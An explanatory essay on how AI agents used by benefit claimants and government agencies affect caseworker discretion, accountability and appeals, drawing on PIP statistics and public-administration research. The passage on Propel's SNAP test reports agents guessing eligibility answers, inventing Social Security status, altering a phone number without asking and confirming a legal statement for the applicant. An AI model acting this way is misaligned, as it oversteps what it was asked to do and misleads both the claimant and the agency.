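# Discretion and accountability when citizens and government agencies both use AI agents

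## What are caseworker discretion, accountability and appeal?

A caseworker is an official who handles an individual's case, such as an application for a disability benefit. Discretion is the official's freedom to choose among lawful ways of handling the case. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. An appeal, in which an independent tribunal or court reviews an agency's decision, is one way for a citizen to enforce that duty. These arrangements took shape when people both wrote and read the applications. Citizens increasingly use AI to apply for benefits, answer official letters and write appeals, while agencies use it to sort, summarise and decide cases. AI may therefore take over part of the judgement in a decision and part of the work of contesting it.

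### One claim, from form to tribunal

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a British benefit that helps with the extra costs of long-term disability or ill health. About 4 million people in England and Wales were entitled to it in April 2026. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs the benefit. Its statistical release *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) describes a typical claim in thirteen steps and gives the number of cases that reach each main stage.

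Suppose the claimant is a woman with an anxiety disorder that keeps her indoors on bad days but lets her shop and travel on good ones. She registers a claim, and DWP sends her a form headed "How your disability affects you". She may describe a good day and so understate how much her condition affects her. If she misses the deadline for returning the form, DWP can refuse the claim before anyone has considered her condition, unless it has identified her as needing extra support.

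Next, a health professional from an assessment provider assesses the claimant, either from the papers alone or by speaking to her by phone, by video or in person. The government's guide for applicants, *Personal Independence Payment (PIP)*, says the conversation usually takes about an hour. Citizens Advice's *How the DWP makes a decision on PIP claims* explains that the professional considers whether her condition limits a range of daily living and mobility activities and how much help she needs with them, then writes a report for DWP. This takes a good deal of judgement, because the professional has to turn an hour's conversation into a finding about a life that varies from day to day.

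A DWP caseworker then weighs the report against any other evidence and decides. The award has two parts, daily living and mobility, and the caseworker sets each at nil, a standard rate or an enhanced rate. The caseworker also sets the length of the award, which until April 2026 could be anything from nine months to ten years, depending on the claimant's needs and how likely they were to change. Most new awards to people aged 25 or over now run for four years, with a review after three, which is a small example of a general rule replacing officials' case-by-case decisions.

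The claimant learns the result by letter. If she disagrees, she must first ask the agency to review its own decision, which DWP calls "mandatory reconsideration". She usually has one month to ask, according to CPAG's *Challenging a decision*, a guide from a British anti-poverty charity, though DWP can accept a late request within 13 months and can reopen a decision at any time on certain grounds, such as official error. Turn2us' *Challenging a Personal Independence Payment (PIP) Decision* warns that a review can also make an award lower or shorter. DWP has no set deadline for replying, and in April 2026 the median wait on new claims was 43 days. The reply must give the outcome and DWP's reasons for it, according to Turn2us' *Get Mandatory Reconsideration Notice*. She can then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of DWP. DWP sometimes changes the decision in her favour before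 the hearing.

Between January 2021 and December 2025, DWP made 3.6 million initial decisions after an assessment, and 54% of them granted an award. Claimants asked for an internal review of 20% of the decisions. Of the reviews that DWP completed, 16% changed the award and 34% led to an appeal. DWP conceded 19% of the appeals before a hearing. Tribunals overturned DWP's decision in 65% of the cases they heard, but those reversals were only 3% of all initial decisions.

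Neither 65% nor 3% is an error rate. People with strong cases and some stamina are the most likely to reach a hearing, so the tribunal sees an unusual sample, and it may also see evidence that the caseworker never had. The 3% leaves out everyone who did not challenge their decision. The same figures imply that at least about half of completed reviews ended with no change and no appeal. Presumably some of those claimants accepted the reasons and others gave up, but the proportions are unknown. The number of errors found also depends on how thoroughly staff look for them. In 2019 DWP staff began contacting claimants for further evidence during internal review, and the share of reviews that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December.

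### Why officials have room to choose

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, is the classic account of discretion in jobs like these. It covers teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and other public employees who deal with citizens directly and have a large say in how they do it. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines add up to the policy that citizens actually receive, whatever the legislature intended.

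Detailed rules can increase caseworkers' discretion. Lipsky found that the regulations in most American welfare departments were so encyclopedic, and changed so constantly, that staff could follow the basic ones but had to pick among the rest. Scarce time has a similar effect. He cites an observer of one criminal court who found that 72% of cases took a minute or less. Officials under that kind of pressure have no time to consider whether more information would be worth seeking, so they rely on their own shortcuts. People's lives also vary more than any rulebook can anticipate. The public wants impartial treatment, but it also wants a judge or a teacher to notice what is unusual about a person. Discretion still has limits, since politicians and senior officials set the benefit levels and the categories of eligibility.

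Discretion is valuable because it lets caseworkers fit the rule to the person. Lipsky describes US Veterans Administration hospitals that could treat only inpatients, with an exception for veterans awaiting admission. Doctors apparently used the exception for patients who needed treatment but not a bed. When the agency allowed outpatient care, one hospital's pre-admission list fell from 122 to 73 patients within five months.

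The danger is arbitrary or biased treatment, and his example is the Boston Housing Authority. In 1968, under federal pressure to racially integrate its projects, the authority adopted a rule that applicants would be offered homes only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees disliked the rule. They told favoured applicants, traditionally elderly, poor and white, how to qualify as emergencies, and processed the others routinely. Files went missing so often that a clerk could help applicants just by finding their file.

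The doctors and the housing staff both relied on a generous reading of an exception, so it is hard to write a rule that keeps the first practice and stops the second. Some of what happened in Boston was not discretion in the legal sense, because a clerk who leaves a file lost is not choosing among lawful options. Lipsky uses the term for whatever officials can do in practice, and an outsider would learn little of that from the written rules. He also thought that society was unprepared to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". Governments have since automated many of these decisions, and part of the discretion has moved from front-line officials to the people who design the systems.

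### Answering for a decision

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor may be an official or a whole agency, and the forum may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. People generally use the word more loosely, often as a synonym for good government.

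Bovens divides the accountability process into three stages: information, debate, and a judgement that may carry consequences. In a PIP appeal, DWP gives its reasons and evidence, and the tribunal can question them before it upholds or overturns the decision. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" partly because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress for people.

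By this definition, transparency alone is not accountability. An agency could publish the source code of its decision software and nobody might have the standing to question it. But transparency does supply the first stage of accountability, as does a decision record, which stores the inputs, software version, reasons and human actions behind a decision. Without such a record, a forum has little to ask about.

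Internal review is a weaker form of accountability than appeal because the department is judging its own decisions. Only 16% of PIP reviews changed an award, while 65% of hearings overturned a decision. This difference is consistent with that view but doesn't prove it, because only a filtered group of cases reaches a hearing. The amount of review guaranteed by law varies by country.

### The cost of claiming and of challenging

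A tribunal acts on a wrong decision only when someone brings a case, which takes effort. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides the burdens that citizens face in dealing with the state into three kinds.

- **Learning costs** are the effort of finding out that a programme exists and whether one qualifies. Surveys in the United States found that 43% of the people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, had never heard of it.
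- **Psychological costs** include stigma, stress and a sense of losing control over one's own affairs. Some Americans who probably qualified for food stamps did not want other shoppers to see them paying with them.
- **Compliance costs** are the forms, documents and appointments. In a survey of people who were not taking part in the food stamp programme, 40% pointed to the paperwork.

The evidence is strongest for compliance costs. One study that Moynihan and colleagues cite found that helping people apply raised food stamp applications by almost 80%, compared with only telling them they were eligible. There is less evidence that psychological costs keep people from claiming. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) restates the general finding that such frictions can substantially limit eligible people's access to benefits.

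A request for proof of income is a burden, but it also keeps out people who do not qualify. Moynihan and colleagues accept that many burdens serve legitimate purposes. They add that politicians can raise or lower burdens to change policy without a public debate about who deserves help.

Claimants face the same burdens when they dispute a decision. Advicenow, a British site that offers a letter-writing tool for PIP reviews, warns that help from an adviser is hard to get and that most people do most or all of the work alone or with family and friends. It also cites research suggesting that its tool more than doubles the chance of a changed decision at internal review. That figure needs some caution, because people who choose to use the tool may differ from those who don't. But if even part of the effect is real, the outcome of a review depends on how well claimants write as well as on how ill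 they are.

### Which errors, and corrected for whom

An agency can wrongly refuse a benefit, wrongly award one, or wrongly demand money back. People who are wrongly refused have a reason to complain but may lack the means. People who are wrongly awarded a benefit have no reason to complain, so the agency has to find the error itself. In the five years to April 2026, DWP's planned reviews cut or ended 22% of awards and increased another 15%, but these figures mix old errors with changes in people's health between reviews. A wrongful demand for repayment is in some ways the worst of the three errors, because the claimant has usually spent the money and may have to reconstruct years of payslips to show that she owes nothing.

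Error correction means finding and reversing wrong decisions, both in single cases and in the rule or system that produced them. An agency can correct single cases without correcting the rule. In 2021 DWP changed the time it allowed for returning the PIP form, and people who missed the deadline were automatically refused. Many of them asked for a review, and in July the share of reviews that changed an award jumped, according to *Personal Independence Payment*. Such reviews correct individual refusals, and only for people who ask. To correct the system, an agency would have to look for everyone refused for missing the same deadline, including people who never complained, and then reconsider the deadline.

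### AI agents and the four arrangements

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (software that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools such as web browsers, files and email. A citizen's agent applies, corresponds or appeals on a person's behalf. An agency's agent receives, summarises, investigates or decides cases for a public body. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agents broadly and includes ordinary consumer chatbots, because most can now search the web.

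The paper also matches what agents can do to the three burdens. An agent can put eligibility rules into plain language, fill in forms, keep track of deadlines, and handle the follow-up calls that wear people down. If claiming becomes easier, more people will probably claim. The paper calls the possible result agentic flooding, an AI-driven rise in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service.

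Either side, both or neither may have an agent, which gives four arrangements.

| Who uses an agent | What happens to a claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The claimant writes and a caseworker reads and decides | Long-standing research on front-line offices, such as that of Lipsky |
| Agency only | Software sorts, summarises or decides, and the claimant responds unaided | Inquiries and court cases about older automated systems; experiments with human reviewers |
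| Citizen only | An agent drafts or files, and a caseworker reads the result | Caseload figures and official statements, such as those that Schmitz and colleagues collected |
| Both | Agents write and read on each side, with people supervising to varying degrees | Very little direct observation |

The best-documented failures in the agency-only evidence are Robodebt in Australia, the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands and MiDAS, an unemployment insurance system in Michigan. All three involved older kinds of automation, not AI agents. They are still informative about what happens when a faulty rule runs at scale and claimants have to disprove the result, but less so about systems that write fluent reasons for each decision. Those reasons might make mistakes easier to spot, or they might strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against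 it.

On the citizen's side, Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases across 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in demand to AI. In almost all cases, people used a language model to write text and did the remaining steps by hand. Agents that navigate government websites on their own were not yet evident. Because the collection relies on these attributions, it cannot establish how much of any surge AI caused.

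Any account of what happens when both sides use agents is therefore largely inferred from cases where only one side does. The combined effect may differ from what those cases suggest. A citizen's agent that contests every doubtful debt could expose a faulty rule within weeks, whereas unaided claimants might take years. But an agency's agent could reject all of those challenges by applying the same faulty rule again.

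## How far do citizens and agencies already use AI on each other?

In late 2026, citizens mostly use AI to work out what an agency wants from them and to write back. Agencies mostly use it to answer questions and to handle single steps in a case. Software that takes a claim from start to finish appears mainly in tests and pilots.

### What people ask chatbots about government

About 1% of requests to Gemini, Google's chatbot, concern dealings with government, according to Schmitz and colleagues, citing a study by Google researchers. The study, *ATLAS v1.0*, sorted millions of conversations from early April 2026 by subject and compared the American ones with a national survey of how people spend their time. Government services and civic duties had almost twenty times as large a share of AI conversations as of people's time outside work and sleep, partly because people spend so little time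 on them. Around half of the conversations on these subjects took place outside office hours.

In *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy* (Armstrong, 2026), Google reports that licences, fines, fees and taxes make up 40% of this use, and social services, including disability benefits and public assistance, make up 15%. If those shares apply to the same 1%, between one and two requests in every thousand are about social services. The tax share may be higher than usual because Google collected the conversations shortly before the American filing deadline.

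These figures measure requests, and Google notes that a finished conversation does not show that the user achieved anything. Other data suggest that many such requests involve paperwork. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined political conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. Government services accounted for about 19% of them, against 5% for elections and voting, and many involved work on documents.

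Some tools are much narrower than a general chatbot. Propel, an American company that builds technology for people on food stamps (officially called SNAP), tested two for people whose payments had stopped. Propel's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes a step-by-step web form and a chat tool that combined a language model with a detailed written guide. The aim was to find the smallest fix, such as sending in a late report or signing an unsigned form, so that people didn't have to reapply from scratch.

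### Can an agent file a claim?

In *RADAR*, a World Bank study, Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026) tested how well AI can explain public services and reach the right web page in 166 countries. They asked four language models about 20 services in each country and scored the answers on how specific, detailed and well supported by official sources they were. They then had agents find out how to obtain a birth certificate online and continue until the site asked for a login. On a ten-point scale, the published figures imply an average of 7.82 for the answers and 5.45 for the agents. Every country scored lower on the agent task.

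Jordan and colleagues warn against reading much into the size of that gap because the two scales measure different things. The differences between countries are more informative. The gap is 5.12 points in both South Africa and Saudi Arabia but only 0.92 in Estonia, and it is almost unrelated to national income. They attribute it to how governments build their websites. Unstable links, pages assembled in the browser and controls against bots can stop an agent from completing a task that would take a person a few clicks. Some of those controls have a legitimate security purpose, but they also block an honest claimant's agent, and the claimant may learn only that the task did not finish.

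RADAR stops at the login, and for many benefits most of the form comes after that. Checking the facts for 20 services in 166 countries would have taken too much work, so the scoring rewarded answers that cited official sources. A high-scoring answer could therefore still be wrong. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, no language model scores above 70% on 459 questions about SNAP, which range from whether someone is eligible to how to contest a denial.

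Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP? (Part 1)* reports a test in which staff asked two consumer products, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, to fill in California's and Florida's online SNAP applications. The staff invented an applicant, a single woman with no income, and told the agents not to submit anything.

Both agents found the right website and the right programme. ChatGPT managed to upload a bank statement. Claude did not, but it pointed out that the balance on the statement differed from the one in the application. The mistakes were more worrying:

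- The phone number that the staff supplied had a digit too many. Both agents cut it to ten digits and carried on without asking, although Claude had identified the problem.
- Where information was missing, both usually guessed, including on questions that could affect eligibility or the size of the benefit.
- Neither asked for a Social Security number. ChatGPT wrote that the applicant did not have one, and Claude that she had applied for one.
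- Both ticked a box confirming that the applicant had read a legal statement.

Neither agent completed the whole application within an hour without help. Propel calls the test exploratory, and it used only one invented applicant, so it cannot establish an error rate. Newer agents may well do better. Still, the type of mistake matters more here than the number. A caseworker can notice a blank answer and ask about it, but an agent's plausible guess looks like any other answer, and the claimant has formally vouched for it.

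In mid-2026, AI agents were generally weak at long computer tasks. Jordan and colleagues cite OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of such tasks, on which the best agent completed about a fifth. They note that the benchmark does not cover government websites, so it is only a rough guide to how well an agent would handle a benefit claim.

Automated filing has gone wrong before, with much simpler software. In 2015 Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, began faxing SNAP (food stamp) applications to states on behalf of its users, without coordinating with the agencies that had to read them. Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits? (Part 2)* recounts that states received applications containing nothing but symbols and special characters. The federal agency in charge of SNAP had to issue emergency guidance, and Intuit shut the system down.

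The best example of an agent handling real applications is in Riverside County, California. Nava, a company that builds government software, developed an assistant that moves through several databases and benefit websites by itself and fills in the forms (Nava, 2026). Staff at the county's Children and Families Commission review the result, add whatever is missing and submit it. They used it with real families in a small pilot that had ended by August 2026. About a dozen staff took part, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026). Nava's announcement omits the most useful figures, the assistant's success and error rates.

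Public employees operate Nava's assistant, but it helps families apply. It is therefore a citizen's agent with an official between it and the agency that decides. That official can notice a wrong guess about a Social Security number before the form is final, whereas someone using a consumer product at home would have to catch the error alone.

### What agencies run and what they have only announced

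The AI services that governments offer to the whole public mainly answer questions. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes one in Portugal, an assistant that has been available on the national portal, gov.pt, since January 2025. It covers more than 2,300 public services, from passports to retirement pensions. The software looks up relevant pages on the portal, and a language model writes an answer from them. The assistant provides information, and the responsible office decides on any application.

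Britain has taken longer over a similar service. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), more than 10,000 people asked the assistant 26,000 questions on topics such as tax, benefits and visas in two public pilots over 18 months. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service announced that it would widen access, starting with all users of the GOV.UK app. Again the software explains the rules and officials apply them, though a wrong explanation could still stop an eligible person from claiming.

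Jordan and colleagues describe Ukraine's Diia.AI as a services platform that runs on agents, and as an early step by a national government from informing people to acting for them. When he was digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov described the goal as a state in which a single request or voice message is enough to get a result. This is a stated goal, and it does not show how many services already work that way.

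In the United States, the pressure to automate is partly financial. Propel notes that states must now pay 75% of the cost of administering SNAP, up from 50%, and Route Fifty reports that their share of the programme's costs will also depend on how often they pay the wrong amount. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that some states are introducing chatbots to answer eligibility questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Florida's lawmakers have made provision for an AI system that would check eligibility for SNAP. Advocates told Axios they saw little evidence of safeguards. A faulty eligibility check could affect more people than a chatbot's wrong answer to one person, because the fault could affect every application the system checks.

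Tools for caseworkers are at an earlier stage. The non-profit Code for America and the AI company Anthropic have announced a pilot of tools for SNAP caseworkers, who have to interpret complicated rules under tight deadlines. Magesh, Martin and colleagues note in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* that vendors are keen to sell AI to benefit agencies, whose ageing computer systems struggle most when demand is highest.

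Schmitz and colleagues cite research showing that public bodies in some countries use AI to screen and sort incoming applications, draft standard letters and even handle routine cases without a person. But they found no precedent for using agents throughout a service. Most of the AI tools that agencies introduced to cope with surges in demand handle one step. In Brazil, for example, the body that pays temporary disability benefit adopted AI to help detect fake medical certificates made with AI. A claimant unfairly suspected at that one step could still lose the benefit.

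### The "Agentic State"

Some reformers want to go much further than these deployments. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from a government technology centre in Berlin, proposes that AI systems able to "perceive, reason, and act with minimal human intervention" take over much of the work of government. It compares the change to the invention of the bureaucratic state in the 19th century.

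The white paper divides government into ten layers, from service delivery to procurement. In service delivery, agents would tailor services to each person's circumstances. One example is a single mother who is not a citizen, gives birth away from her home jurisdiction, and has urgent housing and health problems. Existing online services for new parents fit the standard case, and redesigning them for every other case costs too much. Ilves and colleagues expect agents to make this tailoring almost free, whether people use their own agents or public authorities provide them. In the back office, agents would read messy data, decide cases according to performance targets, and pass only the unusual ones to people. Governments would also open their data and systems to agents that companies, charities, and individuals operate.

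Rigid forms do fail people like her, but her case would also depend on the software recognising that it is unusual. Ilves and colleagues want a state that is personalised instead of consistent and real-time instead of predictable. That could make decisions harder to appeal, because it is easier to show that an agency has treated someone wrongly when the same rule applied to everyone and has not changed since the decision. They promise that the automated back office would be fully auditable, which would help if the audit trail explained the reasons for a decision as well as the steps.

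The white paper calls its proposal a starting point, describes its view of the technology's reliability as relatively optimistic, and largely leaves aside AI regulation, safety and ethics. It offers no timetable and says that even the most digitally advanced administrations are only beginning to experiment. The groups proposing this future and measuring how ready governments are for it overlap somewhat, since Peixoto contributed to the white paper, and Ilves and Kilian contributed to RADAR.

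### How many encounters have agents on both sides?

There appear to be no documented cases in which a citizen's agent pursued a claim and an agency's agent handled it. Nava's assistant sends its forms through a staff member, Diia.AI offers people an agent that belongs to the state, and Propel's agents stopped before submission.

The closest evidence of an encounter comes from the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected. In 21 of these cases, a public body introduced AI tools explicitly in response to what people were sending it. Besides the Brazilian certificates, they mention British planning consultations, where AI helps to analyse the sentiment of large numbers of public comments. So in some services, people write with AI and officials read with it. But each of the 21 cases covers a whole service, and none establishes that an AI tool read a particular AI-written letter, or that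 AI tools on both sides exchanged replies.

The true number may be higher than the documented one. Schmitz and colleagues point out that officials can often recognise AI in a long letter, but an online form with short fields may look the same whether a person or an AI filled it in. Propel wants agencies to label and track AI-assisted applications, and says that California's benefits website, BenefitsCal, already has a way to identify them. Other systems would need a workaround, such as an uploaded cover page. Until agencies label these applications and also record where their own software handled the case, encounters between two AI agents could go uncounted.

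## Where does discretion go when software decides?

Caseworkers began losing discretion to software decades before language models existed. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the change at two Dutch agencies, one that paid student grants and one that collected traffic fines. It concludes that the important choices had passed from the officials who handled cases to the people who designed the systems.

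### From the front desk to the design office

The Dutch student grants office started as a street-level bureaucracy, in which an official judged each case as a whole and often knew the applicant. Officials decided whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how large it should be. The head of the department sometimes turned down students he had seen arriving by car. Officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on. They also gave women smaller grants, on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes.

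The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. To automate each step, it had to standardise the one before. A template for decision letters needed a fixed set of outcomes, which needed a standard assessment, which needed a form that asked everyone for the same facts. By the early 1980s officials could only accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in great detail. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer produced the decision, and an official considered the case only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy.

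From about 1996 the agency moved towards a system-level bureaucracy, in which staff have no part in ordinary cases. Students entered their own data, and the software drew on records from other bodies, such as the tax authority. The remaining staff built and linked the systems, managed production, or dealt with the public by running help desks and handling objections.

Traffic fines changed much faster. Until 1990 speeding fell under criminal law. A police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case. In 1990 the Netherlands moved traffic offences to administrative law and introduced a shared computer system. Cameras recorded the number plate and a central agency's computer issued a fixed fine, so nobody considered the circumstances unless the driver appealed to a prosecutor. Under the old system, a driver who could show that a road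 sign had been missing might get the fine reduced, but the new law did not allow this. At first the agency did not print its phone number on the notice.

System designers and legal staff still had to decide what the rules meant. They chose the definitions, settled the vague terms and decided which databases to connect. In the student finance system, they coded the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. Such a misreading affects every applicant until someone changes the code. Bovens and Zouridis therefore regard these choices as a form of legislation and ask who holds the designers to account for them.

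A follow-up, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), found that the shift had gone further. Computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and handled some 90% of the 11 million annual tax returns. Legal drafters had become part of the system too, because the government sometimes adapted the law to suit the software. Information managers chose which data to use, and data analysts looked for patterns that might indicate fraud. Caseworkers kept some discretion over the remaining cases, but the software selected most of those cases.

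Two of their findings matter especially for appeals and error correction. Even the agencies' own IT experts could hardly trace the decision rules, because the software had grown over many years and some of the rules were built into the online forms. Some systems also could not delete a decision that the agency had withdrawn. Staff could only attach a note that it was wrong, and other agencies might already have used it in their own decisions.

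Ministers and senior managers still had to approve new software, so their formal authority had not changed, but choices that even specialists cannot find are hard to supervise. Both studies cover large agencies that apply detailed "if this, then that" rules to huge numbers of cases. Neither makes such a claim about schools or social work.

### Does technology curtail discretion or enable it?

Buffat (2015) named two opposing views of such changes in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*. One, the curtailment thesis, is that technology reduces or removes the discretion of front-line staff. The other, the enablement thesis, is that it gives staff and citizens new resources to act with. The Dutch agencies are the standard evidence for curtailment.

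Much of the evidence for enablement comes from work that is harder to reduce to rules. *Digital Discretion* (Busch and Henriksen, 2018) reviewed 44 articles published between 1998 and January 2017. It suggests that technology can strengthen ethical and democratic values, such as impartiality and the rule of law, but weaken professional and relational ones, such as attention to the individual. Several of the studies it covers found that judges, social workers and police officers made better decisions when computers gave them more information. Others found that technology made decisions worse, including one in which a system meant to reduce discretion supplied wrong information.

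Busch also surveyed 125 Norwegian officials for the thesis. Professional identity best explained how important they thought discretion was. So when officials say a job needs human judgement, their view is worth hearing but not neutral, because it also concerns their own standing.

A more direct test found only weak evidence that automation curtails discretion. de Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, surveyed 549 Dutch food and product safety inspectors, 82 of whom used a system that generated a verdict from their observations. Those 82 needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict. They reported slightly less discretion than their colleagues and a slightly stricter approach to the rules. Unexpectedly for the researchers, they also reported taking other people's views into account more. Their lower perceived discretion did not explain either difference in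 approach, and two of the three effects missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The survey measured perceived discretion, which may differ from the discretion inspectors actually had.

Neither thesis holds in every case. Software tends to replace the caseworker where a few recorded facts determine an amount of money, as with child benefit. It is more likely to help where staff have to make sense of a complicated situation and keep the authority to act on what they find. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, a review covering several sectors, similarly attributes the differences between sectors to how decisions were structured before automation. Even where software does curtail discretion, it does so for front-line staff and not for the whole agency, because someone still chooses the rules the software applies.

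### "Good cause" for a missed appointment

Older software could handle a term only if its designers had defined it in advance. Busch and Henriksen found that words such as "reasonable" were difficult for it. A language model can be used to decide whether a letter in ordinary prose meets an open term like this, so some judgement returns to the individual case. That judgement now depends on choices built into the model, the prompt (the agency's written instructions to the model) and the thresholds for approving, refusing or referring a case.

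In an invented example, a man on unemployment benefit misses an appointment with his job adviser, and the rules cut his benefit unless he had "good cause". He writes that his mother, who has dementia, left the house during the night and that he spent the morning looking for her. He has no document to prove it. He also missed an appointment two months earlier.

A caseworker can ring the claimant. She might ask when he found his mother, whether a neighbour helped and what happened the last time, and accept his explanation because the details fit together. A colleague might see a second missed appointment with no evidence and cut the benefit. The decision depends partly on who opens his letter, but either official can explain it to a supervisor or a tribunal.

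A rule engine, meaning software that applies fixed rules, gives him an online form listing accepted reasons, including illness, bereavement and a job interview, each with a required document. Looking for a missing parent is not on the list, so he chooses "other" and the system cuts his benefit, as it would for anyone who gave the same answer. Whoever wrote the list exercised the discretion, perhaps years earlier, without thinking of carers. The failure is serious but easy to describe. An adviser can point to the missing category, and the agency can add it and reopen the cases of everyone who chose "other".

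An agency's agent can identify a caring emergency from the letter itself, compare it with the official guidance and draft a decision with reasons. If the agency has built it to do so, it can also ask the letter's writer the questions that the caseworker would have asked. But if its prompt includes an instruction to be cautious about unsupported explanations from people who have missed appointments before, the agent may recommend a cut and give a polite, well-organised explanation that omits the instruction. Someone could delete that instruction next month, and similar letters would then succeed although the law and the guidance had not changed.

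Thresholds work in a similar way. Suppose the agent scores each explanation between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to amount to good cause, and the agency accepts every explanation that scores at least 0.6. Of the 10,000 explanations it receives each month, 1,500 score between 0.6 and 0.8. If a manager raises the threshold to 0.8, the manager takes automatic acceptance away from all 1,500 people without reading their explanations. Whether their cases then go to a caseworker or lead to an automatic cut is another choice of the same kind.

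The evidence on how well models apply open terms is mixed, and some of it is ageing quickly. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested whether language models could establish the ordinary meaning of legal texts, as some American judges had hoped. The models' answers were not robust, and they correlated at best moderately with people's answers to similar questions. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that models can approximate people's judgements about negligence, consent and the meaning of contracts, and that they improve on current methods enough to justify careful use. Both papers could be partly right, because a model might follow common opinion fairly well over hundreds of questions and still give an unstable answer to one of them. That instability would matter to the man in the example, who has only one letter.

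Newer results show large differences between models. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark of legal judgement, distinguishes applying a rule too rigidly from using discretion without proper grounds. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash avoided both mistakes in 91% of cases, while Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model that anyone can download, did so in only 34%. Adding an agent that searched legal sources to Qwen3.8-27B, another downloadable model, cut ungrounded discretion from 30% of cases to under 2%, but raised excessive rigidity from 15% to 18%. An agency that chose the cheaper model, or left out the search, would be deciding how it treats claimants, even if it recorded the choice as a software purchase.

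### The case for accountable discretion

Even if judgement moves around inside an agency, software might make it easier to examine. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2025) argue that AI can ease a familiar trade-off between discretion and accountability. The more freedom caseworkers have to fit decisions to circumstances, the more those decisions vary, and the harder it is for an auditor to judge them by a common standard. Goldsmith and Yang argue that with AI, officials can gain both discretion and accountability, which they call accountable discretion.

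They argue that software takes over routine work, which leaves caseworkers more time for complicated cases. They also say that because software records what officials did and can flag unusual decisions for a manager to examine, the agency can allow staff more freedom and still see how they use it. In the example, the caseworker would have time to ring the man, and her manager could later see that she had accepted an explanation without documents and ask why.

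In the Swedish municipality of Mölndal, software took over routine checks on applications for social assistance, and caseworkers spent more time with clients. In Malmö, similar tools freed time for more follow-up meetings. Caseworkers in both places still made the final decision when the data were inconsistent or the case called for professional judgement. These examples show that an agency can put the time it saves into casework, though the systems worked on structured data and are not evidence about language models. An agency under pressure to cut its budget could just as easily cut staff. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) warns that austerity is already driving agencies towards language models.

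The second part of the argument is less well supported. Goldsmith and Yang's paper is conceptual, and its diagram of AI relaxing the trade-off illustrates a possibility without measuring it. The paper also describes cases that count against the argument. In Swiss employment services, scores predicting people's employability nudged caseworkers towards easier clients. Judges in Pennsylvania often ignored a tool's predictions of reoffending because they could not tell how it worked. When Brazil's environmental police moved from patrols to dashboards, commanders could see more of what officers did, but such monitoring can reduce officers' trust in the technology.

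Records also have gaps. Goldsmith and Yang cite a Dutch study of subsidies by Jorna and Wagenaar, in which the monitoring system logged officials' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. Zouridis and colleagues go further and conclude from the same research that technology had concealed discretion instead of moving it. A manager with a complete log of outcomes could believe that staff were simply following the rules.

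Accountable discretion is therefore possible, but AI does not guarantee it. In the Swedish version, the caseworker has the time and authority to disagree with the software and does not simply defer to it. If an agency uses an agent, the decision record would also have to include the prompt and the threshold. Otherwise managers could scrutinise the caseworker's phone call while nobody examined the instruction that affected thousands of letters.

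### Unusual people and biased officials

Critics of automated judgement have two further objections, one about unusual people and one about reasons. A statistical tool learns from past cases and works best on new cases that resemble many of them. A carer with an intermittent illness, two part-time jobs and a recent move between regions may resemble very few. The tool can be accurate on average and still fail her, and its average accuracy will not show the failure. Fixed rules cause a similar problem, which Bovens and Zouridis call digital rigidity. The software treats people arbitrarily because it leaves out circumstances that ought to count.

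Caseworkers can respond to an unusual case by finding out more. Child welfare workers in *The Promises and Perils* took ambiguous cases to meetings with colleagues and supervisors, and the language models in the study did not reproduce that process on their own. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested whether off-the-shelf models could decide who should get help with homelessness. The models' decisions matched neither the official points system nor the decisions of experienced caseworkers. Those models are now more than a year old, and *Street-Level AI* left open whether training on local cases would help. The result is still a reason for agencies to test an off-the-shelf model on their own cases before using it.

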